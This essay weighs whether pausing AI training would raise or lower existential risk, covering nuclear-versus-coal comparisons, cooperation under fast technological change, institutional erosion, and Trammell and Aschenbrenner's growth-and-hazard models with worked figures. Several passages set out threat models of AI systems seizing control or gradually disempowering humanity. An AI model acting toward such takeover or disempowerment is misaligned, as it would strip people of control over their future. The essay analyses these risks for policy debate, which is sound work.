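The commenter with experience of regulating nuclear power suggested to Manheim that public opposition helped to make it safe. If so, campaigners deserve some credit for the low death rate that people now cite against them. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was built by the Soviet Union, where people could not campaign freely against reactors. AIER instead gives some of the credit to the industry, because nuclear utilities began sharing their best safety practices, but they may have done so partly because they feared what the public would do after another accident.

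Even if the commenter is right, the comparison with coal still holds. Without strong opponents, nuclear power would have had to kill almost 400 times as many people per unit of electricity as it did to be as deadly as coal, or about 38 times as many to be as deadly as gas. But pressure for safer reactors is different from pressure to have none, and a country can yield to either without yielding to both. The commenter seems to have had this distinction in mind, because the comment ends by calling nuclear power a good example of a middle ground between halting a technology and rushing it.

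Manheim's reply that he was comparing only the reasoning in the two fields is fair, but it limits how much the example supports his case. The studies of coal can show that people sometimes forget to consider what will replace a blocked technology, but not that an AI pause would have a bad substitute.

The anti-nuclear movement may not have reasoned the way Manheim describes. Amory Lovins, one of its leading energy analysts, argued in 1976 for efficiency and renewable power, with fossil fuels used in the meantime. He expected society to change and had a substitute for nuclear power in mind. Renewables took decades longer to become cheap than people like him hoped, and coal and gas supplied much more of the energy. That was a forecasting error, and pause advocates could make a similar one about how soon safety research will succeed.

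### What would replace paused AI

Coal and nuclear stations supply the same electricity, so coal could replace a reactor completely while doing far more harm. Most substitutes for a more capable AI model would differ from it. Customers want the same capability that pause advocates fear, so a substitute weak enough to be safe will meet only part of the demand, while one that meets all of it will carry much the same danger as the original model.

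| Demand that would persist | What could meet it during a pause | Whether the substitute is more dangerous than the halted models |
|---|---|---|
| Routine writing, programming and customer service | Existing models and human workers | Probably not, though it may be slower, costlier or less accurate |
| New medicines and other research | Specialised AI and human scientists | Some biological tools are open to misuse, and patients may wait longer for cures |
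| Military advantage | Secret programmes and countries outside the pause | Quite possibly, since outsiders couldn't inspect the work |
| Profit from the most capable models | Developers abroad or hiding from regulators | Yes for each model if they take less care, but they may build fewer or build them later |
| Better decisions by governments | Human officials, with existing models to advise them | Disputed |

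Older models would meet much of the everyday demand, since their use would keep spreading. They make more mistakes than their successors would, and an employer who wanted a better model might give an old one work it can't do reliably. People could do much of that work instead, as they did until recently. This would cost more, but it would cause no obvious harm comparable to coal smoke.

One LessWrong reader of *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argued that if AI safety advocates blocked government by a friendly superintelligence, they would leave people with something worse, namely more tyranny from human governments. Manheim answered that nobody knows whether a friendly superintelligence is possible, and that governments fail mostly because citizens want conflicting things, which greater intelligence wouldn't fix. His first point is stronger. Nuclear stations were already generating electricity when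 people campaigned against them, so the comparison with coal was between two things that existed. Someone who compares today's governments with a superintelligence that rules well assumes that the dangerous part of the project has succeeded.

Developers outside the pause are the most worrying substitute, and the formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of the prevented progress they would have to replace for the pause to increase the risk. If each advance they make is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as the same advance by a company inside the pause, they would have to replace more than half, ignoring any harm from going without the technology. If it is ten times as likely, they would have to replace more than a tenth. Coal had to replace only 0.3 percent of the lost nuclear power for closing reactors to increase harm, so the case against closing them could hold despite large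 errors in its assumptions. The case against pausing AI depends on how much more dangerous outside developers are and how much of the progress they would replace, and nobody has measured either.

If a pause leads to faster development abroad, only the progress that foreign developers would not have made without it counts as substitution. The work they would have done anyway is a danger with or without a pause. Some might speed up because they saw a chance to take the lead, or because researchers and investors moved to them. Others might slow down, because copying a leading company's methods is easier than discovering new ones and a pause would leave them less to copy.

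In the formula, harm also adds up unit by unit, as deaths from air pollution do, but a single uncontrollable superintelligence could end humanity. If outsiders were certain to build one eventually, a pause could only postpone the danger, and its value would depend on whether people used the extra years to make such a system safe or to persuade the remaining developers to stop.

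## Whether rapid change damages institutions more than standing still

A supporter of pausing can accept the argument in *Safe Stasis Fallacy* that society changes during a halt, but reply that institutions erode faster when technology moves faster. If so, a pause could preserve more than it loses even if institutions got worse throughout. Manheim himself supplied much of the reasoning for this reply in 2025.

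### Postrel and Toner on dynamism

The exchange goes back to *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), in which the journalist Virginia Postrel argued that left and right were a poor guide to how people in American politics disagreed about the future. She contrasted dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. On trade, for example, supporters of open markets faced an alliance of conservatives worried about national sovereignty and left-wingers worried about social justice.

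Postrel's stasis is different from technological stasis. A government that planned all research centrally would fit her description even if its scientists invented something new every week. A country that paused AI training could stay dynamic in most other ways, since people could still start companies, schools and newspapers without asking permission.

Postrel wanted rules that let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine as they like, and protect criticism and competition. The rules should also allow lasting, enforceable commitments and leave room for people to make more specific rules of their own. Contract law comes close to this, because courts enforce what two parties agreed to without deciding what they should have wanted.

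Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, used the contrast in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* to explain why AI safety proposals make some people so angry. The safety advocates she knows adopt new gadgets early and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks the critics who often call them anti-technology or afraid of risk are really objecting to stasis in Postrel's sense. Her examples of stasis include the belief that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, efforts to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, and the push in 2023 to make companies get a licence before training the most advanced models.

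Toner agrees with the critics about several of these policies, but she also thinks advanced AI threatens dynamism. If AI systems took control, or a few people used them to seize power, most of humanity would have no part in creating or discovering anything. But she would consider it a failure to prevent this by "massively concentrating power", and she prefers measures such as transparency, whistleblower protections and outside audits.

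Postrel doesn't discuss a pause on AI training. A pause that lasted until a regulator approved each new model would fit her description of stasis quite well, because developers would have to justify their ideas to a board. A six-month halt that applied to everyone and then expired would fit it less well, although enforcing even that might require more central power than she would like.

### Why cooperation needs stable rules

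Manheim agreed with much of this when he replied to Toner. But he thought that Postrel's ideal depended on lasting commitments, which people can't make if rapid technological change keeps altering their circumstances before they have learned which commitments work.

Manheim's argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, people don't know the outcome but know the odds, like a gambler rolling a die, and can plan around them. In the second, they don't know the odds, the prizes, or which game the other players think they are in, so they can't plan in the same way. He thinks cooperation can survive the first kind but tends to fail under the second, and that rapid technological change moves society from the first towards the second.

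He gives no numbers, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Two fishing firms share a lake and agree to limit their catch. If both keep the agreement, each earns 3 a season, and if both break it, each earns 1. If only one breaks it, that firm earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single season each firm does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Let *d* be the chance that there will be another season. Keeping the agreement then pays at least as well as breaking it when

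3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which is true whenever *d* is at least 0.5.

Now a new kind of sonar lets a lone cheat earn 11 instead of 5. By the same calculation, cooperation now requires at least an 80 percent chance of another season. Two firms that put the chance at 70 percent, which was enough before the sonar, now have good reason to stop cooperating. The local council could restore cooperation with a fine. Before the sonar, cheating on an honest partner gained a firm 2, so a fine of 3 was enough to deter it. The gain is now 8, so the council has to find out what the sonar does and then set a fine above 8.

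The damage depends on how often the equipment changes. If the firms and the council need 10 seasons to adjust to new equipment, the firms cooperate 80 percent of the time when it changes every 50 seasons, but 17 percent of the time when it changes every 12. The council is equally competent in both cases.

Technology can also make cooperation easier. If shops paid more for fish from firms that respect the limit, so that each of these firms earned 4 instead of 3, the minimum *d* would fall to 0.25. Manheim mentions a simulation in which deadlier weapons made people cooperate more within their own groups. He also credits nuclear deterrence with decades of stability, though he admits that only survivors can make that observation. The speed of change determines how long people have to adjust, but we also need to know whether the new situation rewards cooperation.

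Manheim also draws on *Future Shock* (1970), in which Alvin Toffler argued that technology and culture were changing so fast that people were becoming disoriented, anxious and overloaded. Toffler thought societies would become unstable unless they deliberately managed the pace and kind of change. He expected planning by experts to fail because it looked only a year or two ahead, but he also warned that refusing to plan imposes values on the future too, often with worse results.

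Manheim suggests that the past 20 years of the internet, social media and algorithmic feeds arguably proved Toffler right, though his forecast was about 30 years early. That is too generous to Toffler. Rapid change doesn't always have the effect he described, as the rise of trust in Denmark shows. His book is better read as a hypothesis about overload than as a successful forecast.

### Building more and changing the rules

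Manheim doesn't want less of every technology. He distinguishes material progress, such as more housing, better logistics and cheaper energy, from technologies that change the rules by which people deal with one another, such as artificial intelligence and bioengineering. Material progress usually has fairly predictable effects, and he thinks regulators obstruct too much of it. He complains that enthusiasts for progress conflate the two and so treat an argument for building more homes as an argument for building smarter machines.

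The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance, as one of Manheim's examples shows. He argues that cars helped cause the sexual revolution by letting young people meet where their neighbours couldn't see them. Yet an observer in 1910 would surely have called the car an improvement in transport, and so put it with the harmless technologies. Manheim thinks a narrow invention such as the zip is less likely to have surprising effects than a broad one such as the car. By that standard, AI is clearly a broad invention, since people can use it for almost any intellectual task.

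This essay is consistent with his earlier post. In 2024 Manheim warned people worried about AI that standing still has risks, and in 2025 he warned enthusiasts that speeding up does too. He again called the choice a risk-risk trade-off, and he had already told a commenter on *Safe Stasis Fallacy* that "undirected progress isn't a panacea". He says the harm from unlimited acceleration would be ruinous, and he wants society to decide collectively whether to build AI smarter than people. He says little about how it would decide, beyond calling for new norms and cultural attitudes.

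Together, the two pieces create a difficulty for pausing. According to the 2025 essay, institutions need a period of stable rules. But existing AI would keep spreading through society during a halt, according to the 2024 post, so many of the rules would keep changing. A pause on training would therefore give institutions fewer surprises, but not the stable conditions Manheim argues they need.

### How AI could make people less necessary

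Manheim's mechanism could apply to any fast-moving technology. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one specific to AI. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover by a hostile machine.

Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
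2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
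6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

| System | Why it serves people now | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | Firms use AI for labour, so less money reaches households |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and very harmful ideas weaken the communities that hold them | AI can create and spread ideas even when they harm people |
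| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI profits and automated security make citizens less necessary |

The fifth step is that if AI takes most jobs, taxing the profits to pay everyone an income might fail as a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with countries that live on oil money, whose rulers need little from their citizens and often ignore them. The same objection applies to the basic income that Manheim hoped AI's productivity gains would pay for.

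Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they do little paid work and still have a lot of political power in most democracies. Both examples suggest that established rights can survive when a government doesn't need people's labour. But Norway still relies on human officials, police and soldiers, who could refuse to help a government that abolished elections. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which machines also do those jobs, and no country has yet been in that position.

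This is a forecast, and the paper doesn't measure any loss of influence that AI has caused so far. The forecast would require a large change, since by the paper's own figures labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, through electrification, mass car ownership and computers. The researchers answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all intellectual work. Their argument depends largely on that prediction.

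The outcome of replacing people with AI depends less on speed than it may seem to. A society that replaced its workers, soldiers and officials over 200 years would reach the same end as one that did so in 20. Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger, mainly in culture. AI could test enormous numbers of messages to find the most addictive or divisive ones, and people would have less time to learn to resist them than they had to learn to recognise spam.

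A pause on training would help with both problems. It would limit how many jobs AI can do, and it would give people time to get used to the persuasive tools that already exist. But employers and governments could still replace people wherever today's models are good enough, so some disempowerment could happen during the pause.

### How AI could weaken institutions from within

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", including courts, universities and the press, even when people use the systems as their designers intended.

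Hartzog and Silbey give three reasons. Staff who hand work to AI lose their skills and stop passing on what they know to their successors. Automated decisions hide the reasons behind a rule, which makes it harder to challenge or improve. And people who deal with machines instead of colleagues get less practice at handling disagreement. They illustrate the second point with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who refused to pass on a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. They doubt that a machine with nothing to lose would disobey like this.

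The measured effects they cite are much smaller than their conclusion implies. On lost skills, they cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. This shows how individuals judge their own effort, but not that any institution has lost its expertise. In another survey, on relations between colleagues, about half of the people who had received sloppy AI-generated work considered the sender less capable, and 42 percent considered the sender less trustworthy. People would probably also think less of a colleague who sent them careless work written without AI.

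Automated decisions provide better evidence of harm. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud falsely accused about 30,000 parents and left them without any way to appeal. This was a serious failure by a well-run state, and it happened before chatbots became common. But journalists and members of parliament exposed it, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The automated system damaged one institution and others responded, though far too late for many of the families.

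Hartzog and Silbey also point to the US Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI to combine federal data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. It is hard to know how much AI is to blame, because the officials in charge wanted to cut and centralise the government and could have done much of that with ordinary databases.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to a Jotwell review of both papers, he asked what AI was supposed to be worse than. Hartzog and Silbey describe how institutions ought to work, and they admit that real ones have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". A person who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between flawed help from AI and no help at all, so comparing the AI with a good lawyer is misleading. Comparing a technology with what would actually happen without it also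 exposes the safe stasis fallacy.

The reviewer, Paul Horwitz, suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that was already under way. But resisting a new technology can also damage institutions. Horwitz recalls the New York typesetters whose strike against new technology failed to keep it out but helped to close four newspapers, including the *Herald Tribune*.

Some scholars think AI could repair institutions. Ryan Calo has suggested that officials could use computer models to compare the likely effects of many possible regulations, though he also lists serious drawbacks. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that AI could make a bureaucracy more open and more legitimate under three conditions. A named human must remain accountable for each decision, staff must be able to check that the system works, and the bureaucracy must use AI only where doing so doesn't interfere with its duties to the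 public.

Hartzog and Silbey reject this, arguing that people under pressure to save time and money will take shortcuts that weaken the safeguards. They are probably right about many offices. But hospitals and airlines face the same pressure and have kept up demanding safety procedures for decades because regulators and courts punish lapses. Whether AI repairs or weakens an agency probably depends on whether anyone enforces conditions like those of Schmitz and Bryson.

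Their argument is also less useful to supporters of a pause than the paper's title suggests. The harms they describe come from using AI inside institutions, and a halt to training would leave today's systems in use. Someone persuaded by the argument should want limits on where courts, schools and agencies use AI, whether or not companies keep training stronger models.

### The dispute over a conservative vision

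Supporters of a pause could hope to keep existing norms much as they are, rather than only slow their decline. Manheim and a co-author came close to this in a 2025 LessWrong post on a conservative view of how AI should serve people. They argued that people's values really do conflict, that dealing with these conflicts is part of what gives life meaning, and that AI should help communities maintain their institutions and settle their disputes. Many other writers on AI imagine a future in which disagreement and frustration have largely disappeared.

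One example is a parent who doesn't want to give a ten-year-old a smartphone. Once every other child has one, the parent can hardly refuse, so a rule that many families wanted disappears without anyone voting against it. This can happen even if the technology spreads without improving.

A critic replied that the post offered no evidence that anyone could preserve such norms once AI became much more capable than people. The critic argued that communities that kept the old rules would lose money and resources to those that dropped them, and that this competition would erode the norms. Ordinary growth, the critic added, had been overturning norms for 250 years, whatever conservatives wanted. The critic saw only three ways to avoid this outcome: highly capable AI might not arrive soon, a single power might take over the world and protect traditional communities by force, or regulators might slow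 AI down enough for society to settle after each advance.

Manheim replied that he agreed about the likely result of the present course, which was why he and his co-author wanted a different one. They had not claimed to know how to achieve it. He also denied that they wanted "eternal stasis" or believed that there must never be AI as capable as people. The critic repeated that the post had not shown its vision to be workable.

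The critic has the stronger argument about feasibility, since wanting to keep a norm doesn't protect it from competition. But the third way out resembles a series of pauses, each lasting until society has adjusted to the previous advance. OpenAI's proposed limits would work similarly, although they depend on whether a company can control its models, not on whether society has adjusted. The historical point also supports Manheim more than the critic seems to notice. If ordinary growth has been overturning norms for 250 years, faster growth would presumably overturn them faster, and slowing it would preserve some of them for longer.

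### Erosion as a function of speed

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes what could happen if AI advances quickly while the American government hardly changes. Courts can't keep up with lawsuits that AI helped to write, regulators can enforce only a fraction of their rules, and private companies take over more and more of the state's work. The specific dates and events are speculation, but the scenario raises the possibility, important for existential risk, that AI's early effects will wreck the institutions people will need to control later, more dangerous systems.

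Speed would have this effect if AI created problems faster than the government could deal with them. Suppose AI creates 10 problems a year that need a new law or regulation, and the government can deal with 7. After five years, 15 problems are unsolved. If a pause cuts the number of new problems to 5 a year, the government can deal with those and start on the backlog. If AI had been creating only 6 a year, the government would have kept up anyway, and a pause would have done little to help.

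Institutions might also decline without any new technology. If its capacity fell by 2 percent a year during a pause, slightly faster than V-Dem's steepest measure of democratic decline, the government would clear the backlog in about 12 years. After about 17 years, it could no longer keep up with even the 5 new problems a year. On these invented figures, a short pause helps institutions, but during a very long one they eventually fall behind again. A government could also avoid the backlog without a pause if AI helped its officials work 50 percent faster and so deal with 10.5 problems a year.

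Governments do catch up with new technology, but slowly. Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media, 14 years after Instagram launched. A legislature that takes that long to respond to a photo-sharing app will struggle with AI models that improve every few months. A pause of a year or two would be too short for such a slow response, though a legislature might work faster if it knew the pause would end.

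South Korea is the strongest counterexample to the view that speed alone damages institutions. Few countries have changed as fast as it did after 1960, yet its institutions improved, and a military dictatorship gave way to democracy in 1987. Kulveit and colleagues attribute part of this to the state's need for educated workers, whom it had to teach and eventually had to listen to. If they are right, rapid change strengthened South Korea's institutions because it made ordinary people more valuable to the state. AI could bring equally rapid change while making people less valuable to the state, and in that case South Korea's experience would be little reason to think that rapid change is safe.

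## Adding up the risks with and without a pause

A pause would affect the chance of an existential catastrophe in two ways. It would leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers it already faces, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It might also make the eventual launch of superintelligence safer or more dangerous. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the combined effect.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A family living on a volcanic island might face a hazard of 1 percent a year. This is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people remain in a given condition. If the only way off the island is by boat across a rough strait, the crossing carries a transition risk, which people take on by making a change. Waiting for better weather may make the crossing safer, but the family remains exposed to the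 volcano while it waits.

### Why a permanent halt ends in catastrophe

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner built the model that Pethokoukis relied on when he warned policymakers against slowing AI. They count only catastrophes that people cause, because the estimate they cite puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 a year. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology. The chance that civilisation survives to time *T* is

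*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ d*t*)

where the integral adds up the hazard over all the years from now until *T*, and exp(−*X*) means *e* raised to the power −*X*. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 99 percent over ten years, 37 percent over a thousand years and less than 0.01 percent over ten thousand.

If technology stops for good, the hazard in this model stays constant. The total hazard over time then grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls towards zero, however small the hazard is. A long future is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the total to remain finite.

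Faster progress helps because the world spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage with a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of getting through it is 82 percent. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 90 percent. Faster progress may also bring dangerous inventions forward. In this model it still helps in the long run, because those inventions were coming anyway and the safer stage beyond them also arrives sooner, but people alive at the time could see the risk rise and think the acceleration was a mistake. If no safer stage exists, catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner allowed that concern for the short term could still be a reason to slow down.

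They illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower than today's at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology of the past century again. If this happened often enough, it would presumably end in catastrophe at some point.

The model makes the hazard depend only on technology, so it includes half of the assumption that Manheim criticised, that the danger stays the same if technology does. Stasis is fatal in the model even if institutions don't erode. But if society keeps changing, the hazard could rise or fall during a halt. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent a year. After 200 years, the chance of survival is 82 percent if the hazard stays constant, 53 percent if it grows by 1 percent a year, and 92 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent a year. In the last case, the total hazard over all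 time is finite, and civilisation has about a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without any new technology. Better treaties or more careful governments might produce such a decline, though nobody has shown that they could sustain it for centuries. Over ten years, the total risk is about 1 percent in all three cases.

### How wealth could buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safer stage. If technology has raised the hazard so far, it might continue to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer.

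In their fuller model, *A* is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

where δ̄ is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it offers, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, the hazard halves.

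How much people choose to spend on safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, a person whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar only about 35 percent as much as before, so they would give up nearly three times as many dollars for the same benefit in safety. A richer person also has a better life to lose. When γ is above 1, these effects are strong enough for the hazard to rise at first and then fall towards zero, so survival is possible. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises early in economic growth and falls once people can afford to clean it up.

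*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models by Chad Jones in 2016 and Aschenbrenner in 2020 in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and a society that gets rich enough will "pivot to safety". In the 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. He made the argument for a general audience in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky" and that growth leads to safety. But he acknowledged in the 2020 paper that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds to risk quickly enough and safety research yields less and less.

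In the 2024 simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, halting all technology for ten years and then resuming as before would lower it by about 0.6 points. With the whole human future at stake, that loss might be enormous. But a pause on AI would halt much less than all technology, and it would need to make superintelligence only slightly safer to make up for the loss.

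The wealth effect also assumes that somebody can choose how much safety to buy for everyone. A commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the main difficulty is coordination, since governments that fear conquest will spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they are. The same could be true of AI companies, which have more money than almost any earlier industry and still complain that competition prevents them from slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and cite other researchers who think present spending on existential risk is far too low. But they reply that slower progress would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. For AI, the failure might only need to last until the first superintelligence is built.

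### When the danger comes from the experiment

Speed matters less when the danger comes from trying a technology for the first time than when it comes from living with one, as in the cases so far. In Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries some chance of disaster when people develop it. Suppose there are 20 experiments ahead, each with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all 20 is 82 percent, whether they take 20 years or 200, so spacing them out would not by itself reduce the risk. Stopping for good after ten would raise the chance of survival to 90 percent.

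Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this with a number ζ. If people make no adjustment for safety, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time the experiments take, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, as in Jones's model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because experiments are more dangerous when they happen together. If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces the total risk.

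AI development could plausibly have a ζ above 1. When several companies race, each has less time to test a model, and nobody has time to learn from one model's failures before the next model appears. Slowing down would then help even if every experiment eventually took place. A safety policy could weaken this effect if it covered many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects people equally well whether one laboratory or ten are working on viruses. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they have not studied transition risk thoroughly, and that faster progress could raise or lower it.

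They also give an example in which acceleration turns likely survival into certain catastrophe. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is technology and *x* now stands for everything else that affects safety. These other factors improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, so *x* = (1 + *t*)⁻² after *t* years, while technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*. The total hazard is finite if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1 it is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

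Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. With *k* at 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is only 2 percent, so civilisation has a 98 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. With *k* at 1.5, the yearly hazard still falls, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. The chance of surviving is 83 percent over 100 years and 14 percent over 10,000 years, and eventual catastrophe is certain.

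This example is closer to what pause advocates believe about AI than the main model is. They think researchers need a certain number of years to learn to control a superintelligence, and that more powerful systems won't shorten that time enough. If they are right, slowing *A* while *x* continues to improve lowers the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes the related point that a few years of putting protective technology ahead of dangerous technology could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. But the example would mislead if safety researchers learned mostly by studying the latest models, because a halt to training would then slow *x* as well.

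### What the latest version claims

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They are partly answering other economists who had studied the trade-off between growth and survival in models where stagnation is perfectly safe. Those models are the clearest known examples of the assumption that stasis is safe, although economists often assume things for simplicity without believing them.

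*Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage that explains the reasoning. Permanent stagnation can lower transition risk because the most dangerous experiments never happen. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen faster, there is also a limit to how fast the world should grow. But if there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is above zero.

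2PM concludes that a pause "merely increases exposure time" and that caution should mean steering, never braking. This goes beyond the paper, because a positive growth rate can be the safest permanent rate even if temporarily halting one technology would also reduce risk. Someone who intends to drive across a desert before the water runs out can still stop to repair the brakes. The paper does refute the argument for halting all technology forever in order to survive forever. Almost nobody in the AI debate wants this, and even the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply only to superintelligence.

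### A ten-year pause in numbers

The two kinds of risk can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose developers can either launch superintelligence now, with a chance *p*₀ of existential catastrophe, or wait *T* years and launch it with a chance *p*₁. During the wait the world accumulates a hazard *H* from everything else. Assume for now that a successful launch ends this background hazard, because a well-behaved superintelligence would protect people from war, pandemics and other dangers. The chance of coming through safely is then 1 − *p*₀ without the pause and exp(−*H*)(1 − *p*₁) with it. The pause lowers total risk if

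exp(−*H*)(1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀

Suppose a pause would last ten years and the transition risk without it is 10 percent. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, *H* is 0.01, and the pause is worthwhile if it brings the transition risk below about 9.1 percent. If institutional erosion raises the yearly hazard by about 7 percent a year, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent over the decade, *H* is about 0.014 and the transition risk has to fall below about 8.7 percent. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the transition risk has to fall below about 0.5 percent.

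All these inputs are illustrative. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *p*₀ and shows how low *p*₁ must be for a ten-year pause to reduce total risk.

| Transition risk without a pause | Hazard constant at 0.1% a year | Hazard doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% a year | Hazard constant at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 4.0% | Below 3.6% | No reduction is enough |
| 10% | Below 9.1% | Below 8.7% | Below 0.5% |
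| 20% | Below 19.2% | Below 18.8% | Below 11.6% |
| 50% | Below 49.5% | Below 49.3% | Below 44.7% |

Erosion has a small effect here because the hazard is small to begin with. Doubling the hazard over the decade raises the required improvement by less than half a percentage point. The size of the background hazard matters much more. If it is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause has to make AI only slightly safer to be worthwhile. If it is 1 percent a year, someone who puts the danger from AI at 10 percent should almost certainly not want to wait that long.

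Erosion could do more damage by raising *p*₁. A weak regulator might approve a dangerous system, or a government might lose the ability to stop a secret project. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the transition risk from 10 to 6 percent, but weaker institutions add back 3 points, leaving it at 9 percent. The pause then barely passes the test if the background hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, and fails if the hazard doubles. Most of the planned benefit is lost, nearly all of it through the higher *p*₁. A critic who worries about institutional decline should therefore concentrate on how it would affect the eventual launch, because adding a few points to the transition risk would outweigh a doubling of the background hazard.

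Bostrom describes several other ways a pause could raise *p*₁. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training was on hold, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended, without people having lived with the intermediate systems. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later, more useful one. He gives no probabilities for these possibilities, so they are reasons to doubt an optimistic value of *p*₁ but not enough to estimate it.

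### What published estimates imply

The 0.1 percent in the first column is roughly what the usual sources suggest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose it to match a figure that Nicholas Stern assumed for discounting the future in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century from each of several causes. Leaving out AI, his figures combine to about 9 percent, or just under 0.1 percent a year. Most of this risk comes from engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has foreseen. Both Stern's and Ord's estimates are largely judgement.

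Ord put the risk from unaligned AI over the century at 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Someone who accepted Ord's figures and treated his 10 percent as the risk of launching now would favour a ten-year pause if it removed at least a tenth of that risk.

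Scott Alexander puts the risk from AI at 20 percent and the risk without it at about 7 percent a decade. On those figures, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI to about 14 percent to avoid raising the total risk. This calculation overstates the risk of waiting, because the 7 percent figure covers more than existential catastrophe and is probably too high for the first decade.

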